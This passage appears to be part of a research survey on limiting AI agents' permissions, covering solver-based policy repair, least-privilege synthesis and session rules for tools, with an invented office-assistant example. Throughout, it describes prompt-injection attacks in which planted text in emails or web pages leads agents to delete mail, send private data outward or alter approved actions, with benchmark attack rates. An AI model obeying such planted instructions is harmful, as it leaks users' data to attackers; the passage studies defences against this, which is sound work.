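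A harder test is whether the policy matches what the requirements mean. On 200 cases with separately prepared reference policies, AutoCedar's policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference in 178 (89.0%). When the same model wrote the policy without the loop, it matched the reference in 132 (66.0%). AutoCedar failed to finish three cases. In the other 19 failures, the policy met its target but the target was wrong, usually because a floor required access that the reference denied. This suggests that administrators gain more from reviewing the target than from reading the finished policy. The results may overstate AutoCedar's accuracy on real documents, since a language model wrote the requirements from structured specifications and made them more explicit than most real documents are.

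### Repairing from examples and tests

An administrator who has no complete target can list examples instead. Hall, Ungaro and Eiers (2025), in *CloudFix*, start with a faulty policy for Amazon's cloud and a list of requests that it must allow or deny. For each request that the policy gets wrong, a solver finds the cause:

- a rule allows a request that the policy should deny;
- a rule denies a request that the policy should allow; or
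- no rule allows a request that the policy should allow.

A language model rewrites the policy using this diagnosis, and the solver checks the result against the list. CloudFix repeats this up to five times. The researchers tested it on 282 faulty policies from a support forum, using generated requests, and compared it with a version that gave the model no diagnosis.

| Requests per policy | Fully repaired without diagnosis | Fully repaired with diagnosis |
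|---|---|---|
| 10 | 48.2% | 84.0% |
| 20 | 52.8% | 60.3% |
| 30 | 22.3% | 54.3% |
| 50 | 0% | 2.5% |

The collapse at 50 requests probably has more to do with the model than the method. The model was CodeLlama, which is small, with seven billion parameters, and sometimes repeated invalid text until it ran out of space. The narrower guarantee is a more lasting weakness, because the solver confirms only the requests on the list. In tests, repaired policies correctly decided 84.9% of similar requests that weren't on the list.

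Tests give similar assurance. *RegoMender* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,159 real faults in policies written in Rego, another policy language. In 698 of them, fixing the first error exposed a different kind of error, which is a good reason to check again after every change. The RegoMender tool uses several cooperating language-model agents and can undo changes when it stops making progress. Its repairs passed the available tests in 77.9% of cases. Only 196 of the faults were in policies that passed Rego's basic checks but failed a test, so the 77.9% mostly reflects faults that are easier to detect than a policy that runs normally but grants the wrong access.

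### Repairing how agents coordinate

Agents that share files and exchange messages can block one another even when each has the right permissions. *TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) has a language model design a coordination protocol, which specifies which agents may send which messages and which agent holds each shared resource. The model checker TLC then explores every order in which the agents could act, within set limits. If it finds a fault, such as a deadlock in which no agent can continue, it returns the sequence of steps that led to the fault, and the language model revises the protocol.

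All 48 test tasks eventually passed, 30 at the first attempt and the other 18 after at most four repairs each. Deadlocks caused 20 of the 29 repair attempts. In a typical deadlock, a coordinating agent stops after receiving the expected number of messages. Another agent then has to retry a failed step and sends one more message, which goes unread.

Agents also got stuck less often when they ran checked protocols. In 270 runs on 15 tasks, 14.1% of runs with checked protocols ended with the agents stuck, compared with 31.1% of runs with unchecked ones. Some runs with checked protocols still got stuck because the supervising software controlled which channels and resources the agents used but not the order of their steps.

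A protocol can also pass the check after losing behaviour its task needs, which is a milder version of passing by denying everything. Five of the 29 repair attempts followed a timeout, when TLC couldn't finish its search. The model then simplified the protocol or searched with tighter limits, and on the hardest tasks this sometimes removed needed behaviour. TLC couldn't detect the loss because it checks coordination, not whether the agents achieve their goal.

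### What a concrete counterexample adds

AutoCedar and CloudFix show that detailed feedback helps, but they change several parts of the feedback at once. Hall and Eiers (2026) isolated the effect of the counterexample in *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements*. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 65 questions about what a kidney dialysis machine must do in particular situations. A solver checked each answer against the machine's safety requirements, and the model had up to five chances to correct a rejected answer. The conditions differed only in the feedback the model received.

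| Feedback after a rejected answer | Final answers correct | Rejected answers later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 12.1% |
| A general message that the answer was wrong | 58.5% | 10.0% |
| The violated requirements | 80.0% | 59.4% |
| The violated requirements and a counterexample | 98.5% | 97.1% |

The counterexample led to 12 more correct answers out of 65 than the list of violated requirements did, a gain of 18.5 percentage points. Both groups started with 46.2% correct, so the gain came entirely from the repairs. This may be partly because a counterexample nearly reveals the answer, since it describes a situation that meets the requirements but contradicts the model's answer. That is an advantage in a repair loop, where the checker already has the information, though it would be a problem in an exam.

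The benchmark is small, and its medical questions are quite different from permissions. Eiers also co-wrote the papers on AutoCedar, CloudFix and RAISE, so much of the evidence for this approach comes from one research group. Sarkar's experiment with minimal conflicting sets gives some independent support.

### What a partial fix leaves open

A checker can also predict which unsafe routes a repair would leave open before anyone installs it. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Approval to Execution*, study this in agent software that asks a user to approve an action before running it. Such software often saves the approved action and rebuilds it later. If an attacker can alter the saved data in between, the agent may write to a different file from the one the user approved, and the approval will still look valid.

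The program, APAS-Finder, follows the action from approval to execution. At each step, it records any important value that an attacker could choose. A proposed repair clears a value only if it protects that value until it is used. Any value that isn't cleared marks a route that the repair doesn't close. In one example, the software reloads a saved workflow and then looks up the action's target, content and operation from another source that an attacker can change. Freezing the workflow protects the first step but leaves those three values exposed.

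The researchers applied seven possible repairs to each of four software designs and recorded APAS-Finder's predictions before running anything. The predictions were correct for all 28 combinations, including the exact routes that each inadequate repair left open. A simpler rule, which treated any complete final check as sufficient, was correct for only 16. Its errors included approving four repairs that still let an attacker change the action between the check and its use.

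The researchers wrote the four designs themselves, which weakens the perfect score as evidence. They also tested repairs on released software. Five repairs that APAS-Finder classified as sufficient blocked all 60 altered actions and still let the approved ones run. Three partial fixes left open the routes that APAS-Finder had predicted. One of these, for a program called PromptSpeak, checked only the target of an action, so an attacker could still change the content in all five trials. A repair that checked every argument stopped the attack in all five.

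These predictions depend on facts about the software that people have to supply or confirm. When the researchers deliberately changed one such fact at a time, three of the six changes made APAS-Finder approve an unsafe repair. Getting the facts right also takes work. Two analysts who reviewed four real programs spent a median of 63 minutes per program, and both concluded they could complete the model for only one.

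## How are least-privilege permissions worked out from an agent's tasks?

Least-privilege synthesis starts with no permissions and grants only those the agent needs for its task, whereas the repairs described so far start with all the permissions the agent holds and remove only enough to make it safe. The two approaches can produce different permission sets for the same agent, and for some tasks no set is both safe and sufficient to do the task.

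### Safe sets and sufficient sets

A set of permissions is sufficient for a task if the agent can finish the task with it. Removing a permission from a safe set leaves it safe, and adding one to a sufficient set leaves it sufficient. So if a small set is sufficient and a larger set containing it is safe, every set between them is both sufficient and safe.

The office assistant's six permissions form 64 combinations, of which 29 are safe. The table shows how many of those 29 are also sufficient for each type of task.

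| Task | Tasks per week | Permissions needed | Sets both safe and sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer an email | 40 | m, e | 0 |
| Arrange a meeting | 10 | m, c | 0 |
| Summarise a report | 25 | f | 11 |
| Look something up | 15 | w | 11 |
| Compare figures | 6 | w, f | 2 |
| Submit a form | 4 | h | 12 |

To summarize a report, synthesis would grant the assistant only {f}. Two of the three minimal corrections also allow the task, but they would leave the assistant with {m, w, f} or {f, e, h, c}, and the extra permissions could enable an unsafe path missing from the model.

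No permission set is both safe and sufficient for any of the 50 inbox tasks, because each task needs an unsafe pair of permissions. Adding permissions can't make an unsafe set safe, so a task has a suitable set exactly when at least one of its smallest sufficient sets is safe. A closure computation can check this. Synthesis doesn't include that check, so for an email task it would grant m and e and correctly report them as the minimum, even though the pair is unsafe.

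Granting permissions separately for each task can let the assistant do more tasks than one fixed repair. It could do all 50 of the other tasks, instead of the 46 that the best fixed repair allows, because it could hold w and f while comparing figures and h while submitting a form. This is safe only if nothing carries over between tasks. If the assistant still has a private file and a stranger's web page in memory when it receives h, it effectively holds {w, f, h}, which is unsafe.

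### Tasks with several smallest grants

The table gives each task one list of needs, but online services often have several permissions that authorise the same operation. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) studied the tables in which Microsoft and Google publish these alternatives. A sufficient grant must include at least one authorising permission for each operation in the task. Finding the smallest grants is therefore another hitting-set problem, except that the agent now receives the permissions in the hitting set instead of losing them.

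Xu counts one grant as smaller than another only if the other allows all the same operations and more. On Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's workplace services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of tasks had two or more minimal grants. On Google's services, the figure was 3.2%. Xu generated the tasks from the structure of the tables, so these percentages don't measure how often a working agent would have to choose between minimal grants.

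One Google task is to read information about a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. Two permissions are each minimal for it:

| Permission | Operations allowed | Operations that change something |
|---|---|---|
| `bigquery` | 286 | 144 |
| `cloud-platform.read-only` | 565 | 61 |

The first allows operations in 10 services, compared with 27 for the second, but it allows more changes. An administrator should therefore prefer the second to limit damage and the first to limit exposure of data in other services.

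A single privilege score can hide such differences. Microsoft rates its permissions on a four-level scale. Two permissions that are each enough for the same task both have the highest rating, but one gives access to 355 operations and the other to 11.

Whether a task is safe can also depend on which minimal grant the agent receives. Suppose the office assistant could read web pages either from the cached index, using w, or live, using a new permission v. It could then compare figures with either {w, f} or {v, f}. Only {w, f} is safe, because live fetching also provides an outward channel. A solver that only counted permissions would rank the two grants equally, since each has two.

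### Permission hierarchies

A program can work out the permissions a known plan needs when services publish which operations each permission covers. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) does this with OAuth, the standard protocol for giving an app limited access to an online account. It places one OAuth permission, called a scope, above another if the first covers every operation the second does and more.

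The agent first submits a plan that lists the operations it wants to perform. Let *S*ᵢ be the scopes that would authorise operation *i*, and let *x*ᵥ be 1 if the agent receives scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't. MiniScope then solves an integer program:

minimise Σ cost(*v*) · *x*ᵥ

subject to Σ *x*ᵥ ≥ 1 over the scopes *v* in *S*ᵢ, for every operation *i*

Each scope's weight is the number of operations it covers. This is a minimum-weight hitting set problem, and it has the weakness of additive weights described earlier, since the total includes operations shared by two overlapping scopes twice.

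The simpler rule of picking the narrowest scope for each operation can grant needlessly broad access overall when one scope could have covered several operations. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 operations have scopes on more than one branch of the hierarchy. Scope names aren't a reliable guide to breadth either. The Calendar scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events, but it covers fewer operations.

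MiniScope starts with no permissions and prompts the user to approve any that the agent's plan requires. The user can allow them once, for the session or permanently, or refuse. Suppose a user asks the agent to reply to an email that contains a planted instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, and MiniScope prompts the user to approve full access to the mailbox. The user can notice that replying doesn't require this and refuse.

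This depends on the attack needing a new permission. If the planted text asked the agent to send private data in its reply, the permission to send would already cover it. Zhu and colleagues exclude attacks that use only the granted scopes from their guarantee. For the office assistant, MiniScope would correctly find that answering an email requires m and e, so the user would have to approve an unsafe pair to complete the task.

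The researchers tested the solver on made-up requests for ten real applications, including Gmail and Slack. When they asked language models to choose the permissions, proprietary models matched the solver's optimum 70% to 83% of the time, and open-source models 20% to 34%. Some mismatches may have been reasonable, because the optimum depends on the cost formula and, as Xu points out, other grants may be equally minimal. The solver also found six real connectors with more permissions than they needed.

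In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, users had to confirm something in 18% to 60% of requests, depending on their habits. The method relies on users to catch a bad plan, but users who see that many prompts may stop reading them.

### Usage logs

A log of past activity can show what people or agents actually used. Wu, Jenkins and colleagues, in *Automatically Tightening Access Control Policies with Restricter*, apply this idea to policies written in Cedar, the access-rule language used by AutoCedar. Their program, Restricter, treats any request that a rule allows but the log doesn't contain as possibly unnecessary:

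possible excess = requests the rule allows \ requests in the log

Deleting all of these would leave a policy that allows only exact repeats of old requests. Restricter looks for a general condition instead.

1. It picks a few requests from the possible excess.
2. A solver searches for a condition that blocks at least one of them and still allows every logged request that the rule covered.
3. Restricter adds the condition to the rule and repeats the process, stopping after a set number of failed searches.

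For example, a conference might let every reviewer read every paper, although the reviewers in the log read papers only in their own subject areas. Restricter adds the condition that the reviewer's area must match the paper's. A reviewer can then read a new paper in the right area, even though that request isn't in the log.

The researchers deliberately loosened rules in two invented systems and tested whether Restricter could restore them. It restored all the loosened rules in a classroom system, though with some harmless extra checks, and two of five in a conference system. For the other three, it removed some of the excess access and kept most of the legitimate access. For one rule they examined closely, Restricter removed more of the excess and kept more of the legitimate access when it had a fuller log.

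A short log may contain no example of a rare need. Supplier forms make up four of the office assistant's 100 weekly tasks. If tasks arrive at random in those proportions, a log of 20 tasks has a 0.96²⁰, or 44%, chance of containing no form. With 100 tasks, the chance falls to 1.7%. But a four-week log has about a 92% chance of missing a task that occurs once a year. If a program revoked h because the log contained no form, the next form would cause a false denial, which is the refusal of a call that a legitimate task needed.

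General conditions like the one about subject areas reduce this problem but don't eliminate it. If the conference needed an outside expert for one paper a year, the new rule would block that person. Wu and colleagues therefore intend for an administrator to review every proposed change. The administrator should look especially for tasks that are seasonal or reserved for emergencies, since blocking those can do the most harm.

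A log can also contain access that nobody needed. Restricter preserves every allowed request in the log, including any made by mistake or by an attacker. If an agent had followed a planted instruction, the resulting requests would look like part of its job. A new agent has no log from which to work out permissions.

### Experiments in a sandbox

Unlike a log, an experiment can show whether an agent could have managed without a tool. Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, remove tools from an agent in a resettable sandbox and observe whether it still finishes its tasks. They define how necessary tool *t*ⱼ is for task *τ*, given another set of available tools *S*, as

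*N*(*t*ⱼ | *τ*, *S*) = Pr[*Y* = 1 | do(*m*_S = 1, *m*ⱼ = 1), *τ*] − Pr[*Y* = 1 | do(*m*_S = 1, *m*ⱼ = 0), *τ*]

*Y* is 1 if the agent completes the task, and each *m* is 1 if the corresponding tools are available. The "do" means the experimenter sets the availability, regardless of the agent's preference. The formula is therefore the success rate with the tool minus the success rate without it.

One test agent had 47 tools and often had to find a failed software release in logs and file a bug report. Removing the tool for reading cloud files cut its success rate from 93% to 5%, and removing the tool for creating a report cut it to 8%. The agent used the command line to search the logs in 31% of normal runs, but removing that tool made no measurable difference because the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage instead. A method based on usage would have kept the command-line tool.

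Testing tools one at a time can still mislead when two tools are substitutes. If the office assistant had a second way to read private files, removing either permission alone would change nothing, so each would have a necessity of zero. But removing both would stop the report summaries. This is why the definition includes *S*, the other tools available.

Trying every subset of 47 tools would take about 140 trillion experiments. PRISM instead runs 512 experiments on each benchmark and trains a model to predict whether a task would succeed with a given set of tools. PRISM favours experiments where the prediction is uncertain, many risky tools are available or few tools remain. The predictions were 88.7% accurate when one or two tools were missing and 81.4% accurate when only 20% to 40% remained. Predictions based on usage frequency were 66.8% and 55.4% accurate in the same two cases.

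PRISM then groups similar tasks into roles, so an administrator can review a few sets of permissions instead of one for every task. A separate program assigns each new task to a role based on the task's description. If the choice is uncertain, the agent receives only the tools shared by the two most likely roles, and the user must approve any others.

Luo and colleagues tested PRISM on 325 tasks from three benchmarks.

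| | Full access | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| Average tools available | 45.7 | 9.9 |
| Tasks completed | 79.4% | 78.2% |
| Blast radius | 100% | 15.9% |

PRISM cut the number of tools per role by 78.3%, and the small drop in completed tasks was not statistically significant. When usage frequencies replaced the experiments and the rest of the system stayed the same, the agents completed only 69.5% of tasks and the blast radius doubled to 31.2%. Selecting tools by usage seems to have removed some that tasks needed and kept risky ones that were unnecessary.

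Blast radius is the largest share of high-risk tools that an attacker could reach after taking over any one tool. Luo and colleagues compute it from a graph that links two tools when the output of one can serve as an input to the other:

blast radius = |high-risk tools reachable from the entry point| ÷ |all high-risk tools|

An agent with a low blast radius can still be unsafe. Suppose the office assistant holds only m and e, and its three outward channels count as the high-risk tools. An attacker who enters through the inbox can reach one of the three, a blast radius of 33%, and one channel is enough to leak the data. The measure also uses pairwise links, so it can't express the joint condition that makes {w, f, e} unsafe.

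In a more direct test, agents with full access carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of AgentDojo's prompt-injection cases. With PRISM, this fell to 6.1%. Most of the remaining failures were on tasks that required permission to change something, as expected if no set of permissions is both safe and sufficient for those tasks.

These results are averages over four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Which tools an agent needs depends on its model as well as the task, because a more capable model may work around a missing tool that would stop an older one. Newer agents may therefore need fewer tools than PRISM's roles grant them, though the same ability could help an attacker who has taken over the agent.

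PRISM can also leave out permissions that only uncommon tasks need, because it requires a role's average predicted success to stay above a threshold, and that average can stay high even if an uncommon task fails every time. The experiments cover only the tasks on the list, in simulated environments that are more predictable than real ones. Luo and colleagues also found a few cases where adding tools made an agent less successful by giving it more ways to go wrong. These cases contradict the assumption in PRISM's prediction model that a sufficient set of tools stays sufficient when more are added.

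### A language model's judgement

A language model can propose permissions for a new task without a log or an experiment. *Do Coding Agents Understand Least-Privilege Authorization?* (Yan, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models do this. Its benchmark, AuthBench, has 120 realistic command-line tasks. For each task, a model reads the instruction, examines the environment and writes a policy that specifies which files the agent may read, change or run. People reviewed the correct permissions, and test programs checked whether the agent could finish the task and whether attacks succeeded.

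Frontier models often wrote policies that both left out permissions the task needed and granted unused or sensitive ones. Making a model stricter or more lenient can't fix this, because either change would reduce one kind of mistake and increase the other. More reasoning didn't fix it either. It made each model more consistent in its own tendency, whether that was to grant too much or too little.

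Yan and colleagues attribute the problem to asking a model to find every necessary permission and reject all the others in one step. They instead had models simulate the task and list every permission it might need, then check whether each one was justified and whether it was sensitive. This reduced successful attacks on every model tested. It also improved success on sensitive tasks by up to 15.8% for models that tended to grant too few permissions.

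Xu's results support the idea that discovery is the harder part. When six frontier models were given a list of sufficient grants, and so didn't have to work out what the task required, they picked a minimal one 99.0% of the time. But for 22.1% of their choices, another grant on the list was at least as good on all four of Xu's risk measures and better on at least one.

*Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes a related benchmark in which ten frontier models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, used far more privilege than their tasks required and made more errors when requests were incomplete.

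#### Writing or choosing permissions for each task

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write a policy from the user's request. The policy can restrict both the tools and their arguments, and ordinary software enforces it before every call. The model can update the policy during the task, for example after a trusted tool returns the account number for a payment. Human-written rules, such as a ban on deleting databases, can apply at the same time.

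On AgentDojo, combining handwritten and generated policies reduced successful attacks from 41.2% to 2.2%. Attacks designed to mislead the policy-writing model raised this to 4.0%. One of the paper's examples uses policies generated by GPT-4o, a 2024 model, so the figures may not apply to current models or attackers.

*MetaPermit* (2026) limits the language model to answering five questions about a request and a proposed call, including whether the action is risky, whether the tool is necessary and whether the arguments match the user's goal. Fixed rules then determine whether the call is allowed. An administrator can inspect the rules, but a wrong answer from the model can still lead to a wrong decision. Checking the arguments separately matters because an agent that needs to send an email may have copied the recipient's address from an attacker's message.

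A model can also predict permissions from task descriptions alone. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, trained a small language model on 500 descriptions of office tasks in an invented company and tested it on 100 more. The model chose from 15 permissions for each task, and Noyan gave riskier permissions more weight in the scoring.

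Compared with giving every agent all permissions, limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted risk, and choosing permissions for each task removed 84.2%. The difference shows how much of a department's authority any one task doesn't need. But the measure counts every removed permission as reduced risk, even if the task needed it, so a model that granted nothing would score 100%. At the setting that removed 84.2%, 21% of tasks lost at least one permission they needed.

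Noyan decided in advance that a practical system should withhold a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. No setting met both criteria. At the main comparison setting, Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a needed permission in 11% of tasks and granted an unnecessary one in 42%, while the smaller model withheld a needed permission in 21% and granted an unnecessary one in 23%.

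Noyan also tried banning risky pairs of permissions, such as reading a database and making web requests, across whole departments without a task model. The ban removed up to 13.6% of a department's weighted risk but blocked between 6% and 31% of legitimate tasks in the three departments it affected. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 needed only one permission from the banned pair, which the ban had removed because the department held both. Applying the ban only when a task tries to use both would avoid most of these failures.

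#### Changing the tools at every step

*AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) changes which tools an agent can use during a task, to avoid giving it too many or too few permissions. Before deployment, AgenTRIM analyses the agent's code and runs test prompts to confirm which tools exist and what they do. By default, it labels tools that change something as high-risk and read-only tools as low-risk.

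At each step, the agent proposes some calls, and AgenTRIM sets the available tools as follows:

- if all the proposed calls are low-risk, every low-risk tool is available;
- if all are high-risk, only the proposed tools are available; and
- if the calls are mixed, only the low-risk tools are available and the others must wait.

A language model then judges each high-risk call. It is given a short summary of the task's progress but not the agent's reasoning, so a compromised agent can't use that reasoning to justify the call.

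On AgentDojo, this had the lowest rate of successful attacks among the defences the researchers compared, and the agent completed more tasks than it did without protection. High-risk tools were available only when the agent used them, but many low-risk tools were available and unused because Betser and colleagues chose to let the agent explore with them.

For the office assistant, m, w and f would all be low-risk, and the three channels would be high-risk. AgenTRIM would make the assistant read an email in one step and reply in another, so m and e would never be available together. But the assistant would still remember the email when it replied. Over the whole task it would hold {m, e}, and only the judge would prevent a leak. The judge's summary draws on the results of earlier calls, so planted text might influence the summary too.

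### When an attacker influences the request

A model can write a perfect policy for the wrong task. Suppose a user pastes a supplier's message asking for last year's accounts into a request and tells the office assistant to deal with it. The policy model grants f and e, software enforces the policy exactly, and the accounts go to whoever wrote the message. In the assistant's model, {f, e} counts as safe because neither permission brings in outsiders' text, but here the request already contains it.

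Progent's guarantee excludes this case because Shi and colleagues assume that the user's request is harmless. For MiniScope, Zhu and colleagues make a weaker assumption, trusting the user's intent but not everything in the prompt, and they rely on the user to notice an unsuitable permission. Noyan warns that the task model will grant too much if an attacker can alter the description it reads. The same risk applies when one agent writes the task description for another, since the first agent may have read text planted by an attacker.

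One safeguard is to ask the user about anything the request leaves open. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) presents PAuth, which derives permissions from the wording of a task. If the user says to follow the instructions in a file, PAuth should prompt for approval, because the user hasn't stated what those instructions are. If the request includes the details, the matching calls should go ahead. The researchers test this with 100 tasks and 634 hostile calls, in a benchmark also called AuthBench but unrelated to Yan and colleagues'. Surapani and colleagues note that a manipulated prompt could still lead such a system to grant more than the user intended. They argue that researchers should measure false denials and the burden on users as well as attacks prevented.

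Another safeguard is to require evidence of authorisation that an attacker can't write. *Risk-aware causal gating*, the method in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, keeps a list of facts established so far in a task. Each tool has a set of facts *R* that it needs in order to work, and each risky tool also has a set of facts *α* that authorise its use. If *s* is the current list, the agent can see a risky tool only when

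*R* ⊆ *s* and *α* ⊆ *s*

and the tool is on the preferred route to the goal. An agent asked to summarise an email never sees the sending tool, because sending is not on that route. An agent asked to reply sees it only after a trusted step has confirmed the recipient.

The method favors safer routes, even if they are somewhat longer. It chooses the route with the lowest score, where each tool adds 1, a moderately risky tool adds a further *λ*, and a high-risk tool adds a further 4*λ*. A safe route with five more tools than a route containing one high-risk tool therefore scores lower when 4*λ* is greater than 5, or *λ* is above 1.25. The administrator can raise *λ* for an agent whose mistakes would do serious harm.

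In a purpose-built benchmark, the method never exposed an unauthorised high-risk tool, and planted instructions never led to the high-risk calls they targeted. Agents could still finish tasks that required authorisation. The same pattern held for seven language models, including Claude Opus 4 and GPT-OSS 120B. But the defence failed when planted text was allowed to create the authorising facts, so an email, for example, must not be able to establish that the user approved its instructions.

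Even real authorisation doesn't make every use of a tool safe. Suppose the office assistant confirms the recipient of a reply by checking who sent the original email. An attacker who emails the inbox is then a confirmed recipient, and the assistant can see the sending tool. The method doesn't control what the assistant writes, so the reply could still contain private data.

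## Can a narrower change than removing a tool close the path?

Repairs that only remove whole permissions prevent the office assistant from doing at least 54 of its 100 weekly tasks. An administrator can also limit a tool's arguments, refuse a call because of what happened earlier, track where data came from, ask a person to approve a single call, or divide the work between agents. Adding these options can reduce the smallest possible loss but never increase it, because the solver can still choose the old repairs.

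Whole permissions give only coarse control because they name a tool, not what the agent may do with it. *Access Control for Agentic AI* (Wei and Xiong, 2026) points out that a permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail. It proposes defining an agent's authority by its effects, such as what data it may disclose and to whom, or how much money it may spend.

### Limits on arguments

Suppose, in this invented example, that 30 of the assistant's 40 weekly email replies and 8 of its 10 invitations go to colleagues. The policy forbids private data from leaving the organisation, so an email tool that can reach only colleagues is no longer an outward channel. The administrator can therefore restrict e and c to colleagues and remove only h. This loses ten replies, two invitations and four supplier forms, or 16 tasks instead of 54.

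Limiting h to suppliers' websites would save the four forms but break the policy, because a planted instruction could still make the assistant send private data to a supplier.

The repair still allows attacks inside the organisation. A planted email could make the assistant send a private file to the wrong colleague, or pass the instruction on to a colleague whose own assistant can email outsiders. The repair also depends on an accurate list of colleagues, because one outside member on an internal mailing list would make {m, e} unsafe again.

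The limit must also still apply when the request reaches the mail server. Wei and Xiong describe how the instruction "send this summary to Alice" can turn into a credential that permits sending mail, and then into a check that the credential is valid. Each step verifies something, but none enforces the original restriction to that summary and that recipient.

### Why a fixed list is not enough

A list of allowed tools and arguments either always allows a given call or always blocks it. *Runtime Authorization of Self-Generated Subgoals in Long-Horizon Tool-Using AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proves that such a list alone cannot enforce some policies.

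Suppose calls *a* and *b* are each safe alone, but the policy forbids *a* followed by *b*. Software that only checks each call against a fixed list must make the same decision about *b* whether or not *a* has already happened. If the list allows both calls, it also allows the forbidden sequence. It can prevent the sequence only by refusing *a* or *b* entirely, which blocks a call that is safe alone.

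Zhu and Wang acknowledge that earlier research on history-based access control had already established this result. In their example, an agent is diagnosing a failed software release. It may select unreviewed code and may direct public traffic to the selected code, but it may not do both without a review in between. Checking only the final state would detect the problem after the public had reached the unreviewed code.

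Developers often write rules of this kind. To motivate a program that authorises agents' actions, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FAVA*, examined the instruction files for coding agents in public code repositories. They chose AI-agent projects that were new or active in 2026, excluding stubs and projects with fake popularity ratings. In 90% of the projects, the files contained rules about order, such as not committing code before running the tests. More than 40% had nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only for queries to an official service. AI-agent projects may not be typical, and an instruction file is only a request to the agent. Still, for most of these projects, a fixed list couldn't express all the rules.

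### Rules that depend on earlier calls

For the office assistant, a rule only needs to track whether outsiders' text has entered the session and whether private data has. One possible rule blocks e, h and c once both have entered. If every task runs in a new session, the assistant can no longer do any of the 50 inbox tasks, because reading the inbox brings in both at once. It can still do the four supplier forms, which start in a clean session.

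A narrower rule refuses only external sends after that point. It loses ten replies and two invitations, or 12 tasks.

| Change | Tasks lost per week | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Remove e, h and c | 54 | No leak in the model, though planted text can still mislead the assistant |
| Limit e and c to colleagues and remove h | 16 | Private data sent to the wrong colleague |
| Refuse all outward calls after outsiders' text and private data have both entered | 50 | Data carried into a later session; a private file sent out by mistake |
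| Refuse only external sends after that point | 12 | Data carried into a later session; a private file sent out by mistake; private data sent to the wrong colleague |

The session record accounts for little of the saving. Of the 42 tasks that separate the best rule from plain removal, limiting the recipients recovers 38, and the session record recovers only the four supplier forms. Recovering those four also depends on short sessions. If the assistant kept one session open all day and read the inbox first, it could no longer submit forms, and the losses under the two session rules would rise to 54 and 16.

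#### Banned combinations

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) turns session rules into lists of banned combinations. Its software sorts tools into types of action, such as "read" and "send externally", and records which types an agent has used in the session. A pairwise ban blocks either type once the agent has used the other. Longer bans cover ordered sequences, such as reading a document, writing a copy and then sending it internally.

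Pairwise bans work because an agent could complete a banned pair only if the software allowed the second action when the first was already on record, which the ban rules out. The guarantee holds only if the bans cover every forbidden outcome, the software checks actions one at a time, and the list of bans stays fixed during the session. The user's stated task can also lift a pairwise ban before the session starts. Lifting the ban on {m, e} so that the office assistant could answer emails would reopen that path.

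Six pairwise bans, each separating m or f from e, h or c, would close all the assistant's unsafe paths and lose the same 50 tasks as the first session rule. A more exact list would ban m with each channel, and ban each channel after both w and f have been used. That takes three pairs and six ordered triples, because the assistant could read the web page and the file in either order. This list also loses 50 tasks, but it still permits {f, e}, the pair behind the salary leak. The shorter, less exact list is better here, because no task needs both private files and an outward channel.

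In Muruaga's tests, each domain needed bans on three to nine pairs and up to eight longer sequences. On InjecAgent, a public collection of attacks on agents with tools, the full list stopped all 544 attempts to steal data. With one pair missing, 39.9% succeeded. The bans did much less against the 510 attacks that needed only one harmful action. Of these, 60.4% still worked, because the action itself was permitted and only its details were harmful. An attacker could also read data in one session and send it in another, since the record restarts with each session.

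On AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result didn't depend on whether the model fell for the attack. The rate of data theft fell from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. In separate runs, the agent's task completion rate was 13.9 percentage points lower with the system than without it, or 8.6 points lower when a simulated user could approve high-impact actions. The system also ran other checks, including one that compares each action with the stated task, so the bans account for only part of that loss.

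#### Policies for whole sequences

In *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a policy for each task, describing the permitted sequences of calls. The model works from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent reads any outside content.

Suppose a user asks an agent to refund whoever sent them money last week. A list of allowed tools would have to include the one for sending money, so an attacker who controlled the agent could send any amount to anyone. A Sapien policy can require the agent to look up the transactions first, then limit payments to senders and amounts that appear in them. If a request refers to instructions elsewhere, such as a to-do list on a web page, the policy leaves a gap, which Sapien fills with new rules after the agent fetches the page.

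Tiffany and colleagues compared these policies with a separate list of allowed tools for each task. They used AgentDojo and Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer tasks with more than 600 tools. They assumed an attacker fully controlled the agent and asked whether the policy permitted any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. This is a harder test than counting how often a model obeys planted text.

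| Test | Attacks per model | Blocked by allowlist | Blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, four models | 949 | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 20 tasks, four models | 40 | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |
| Toolathlon, all 108 tasks, one model | 212 | 32.4% | 64.6% |

The allowlist did well on AgentDojo because most of the attacks needed a tool that the task didn't. The attacks written for Toolathlon used the task's own tools and data, which is where an allowlist is weakest. The Toolathlon figures therefore probably show close to the largest advantage that sequence rules have over an allowlist.

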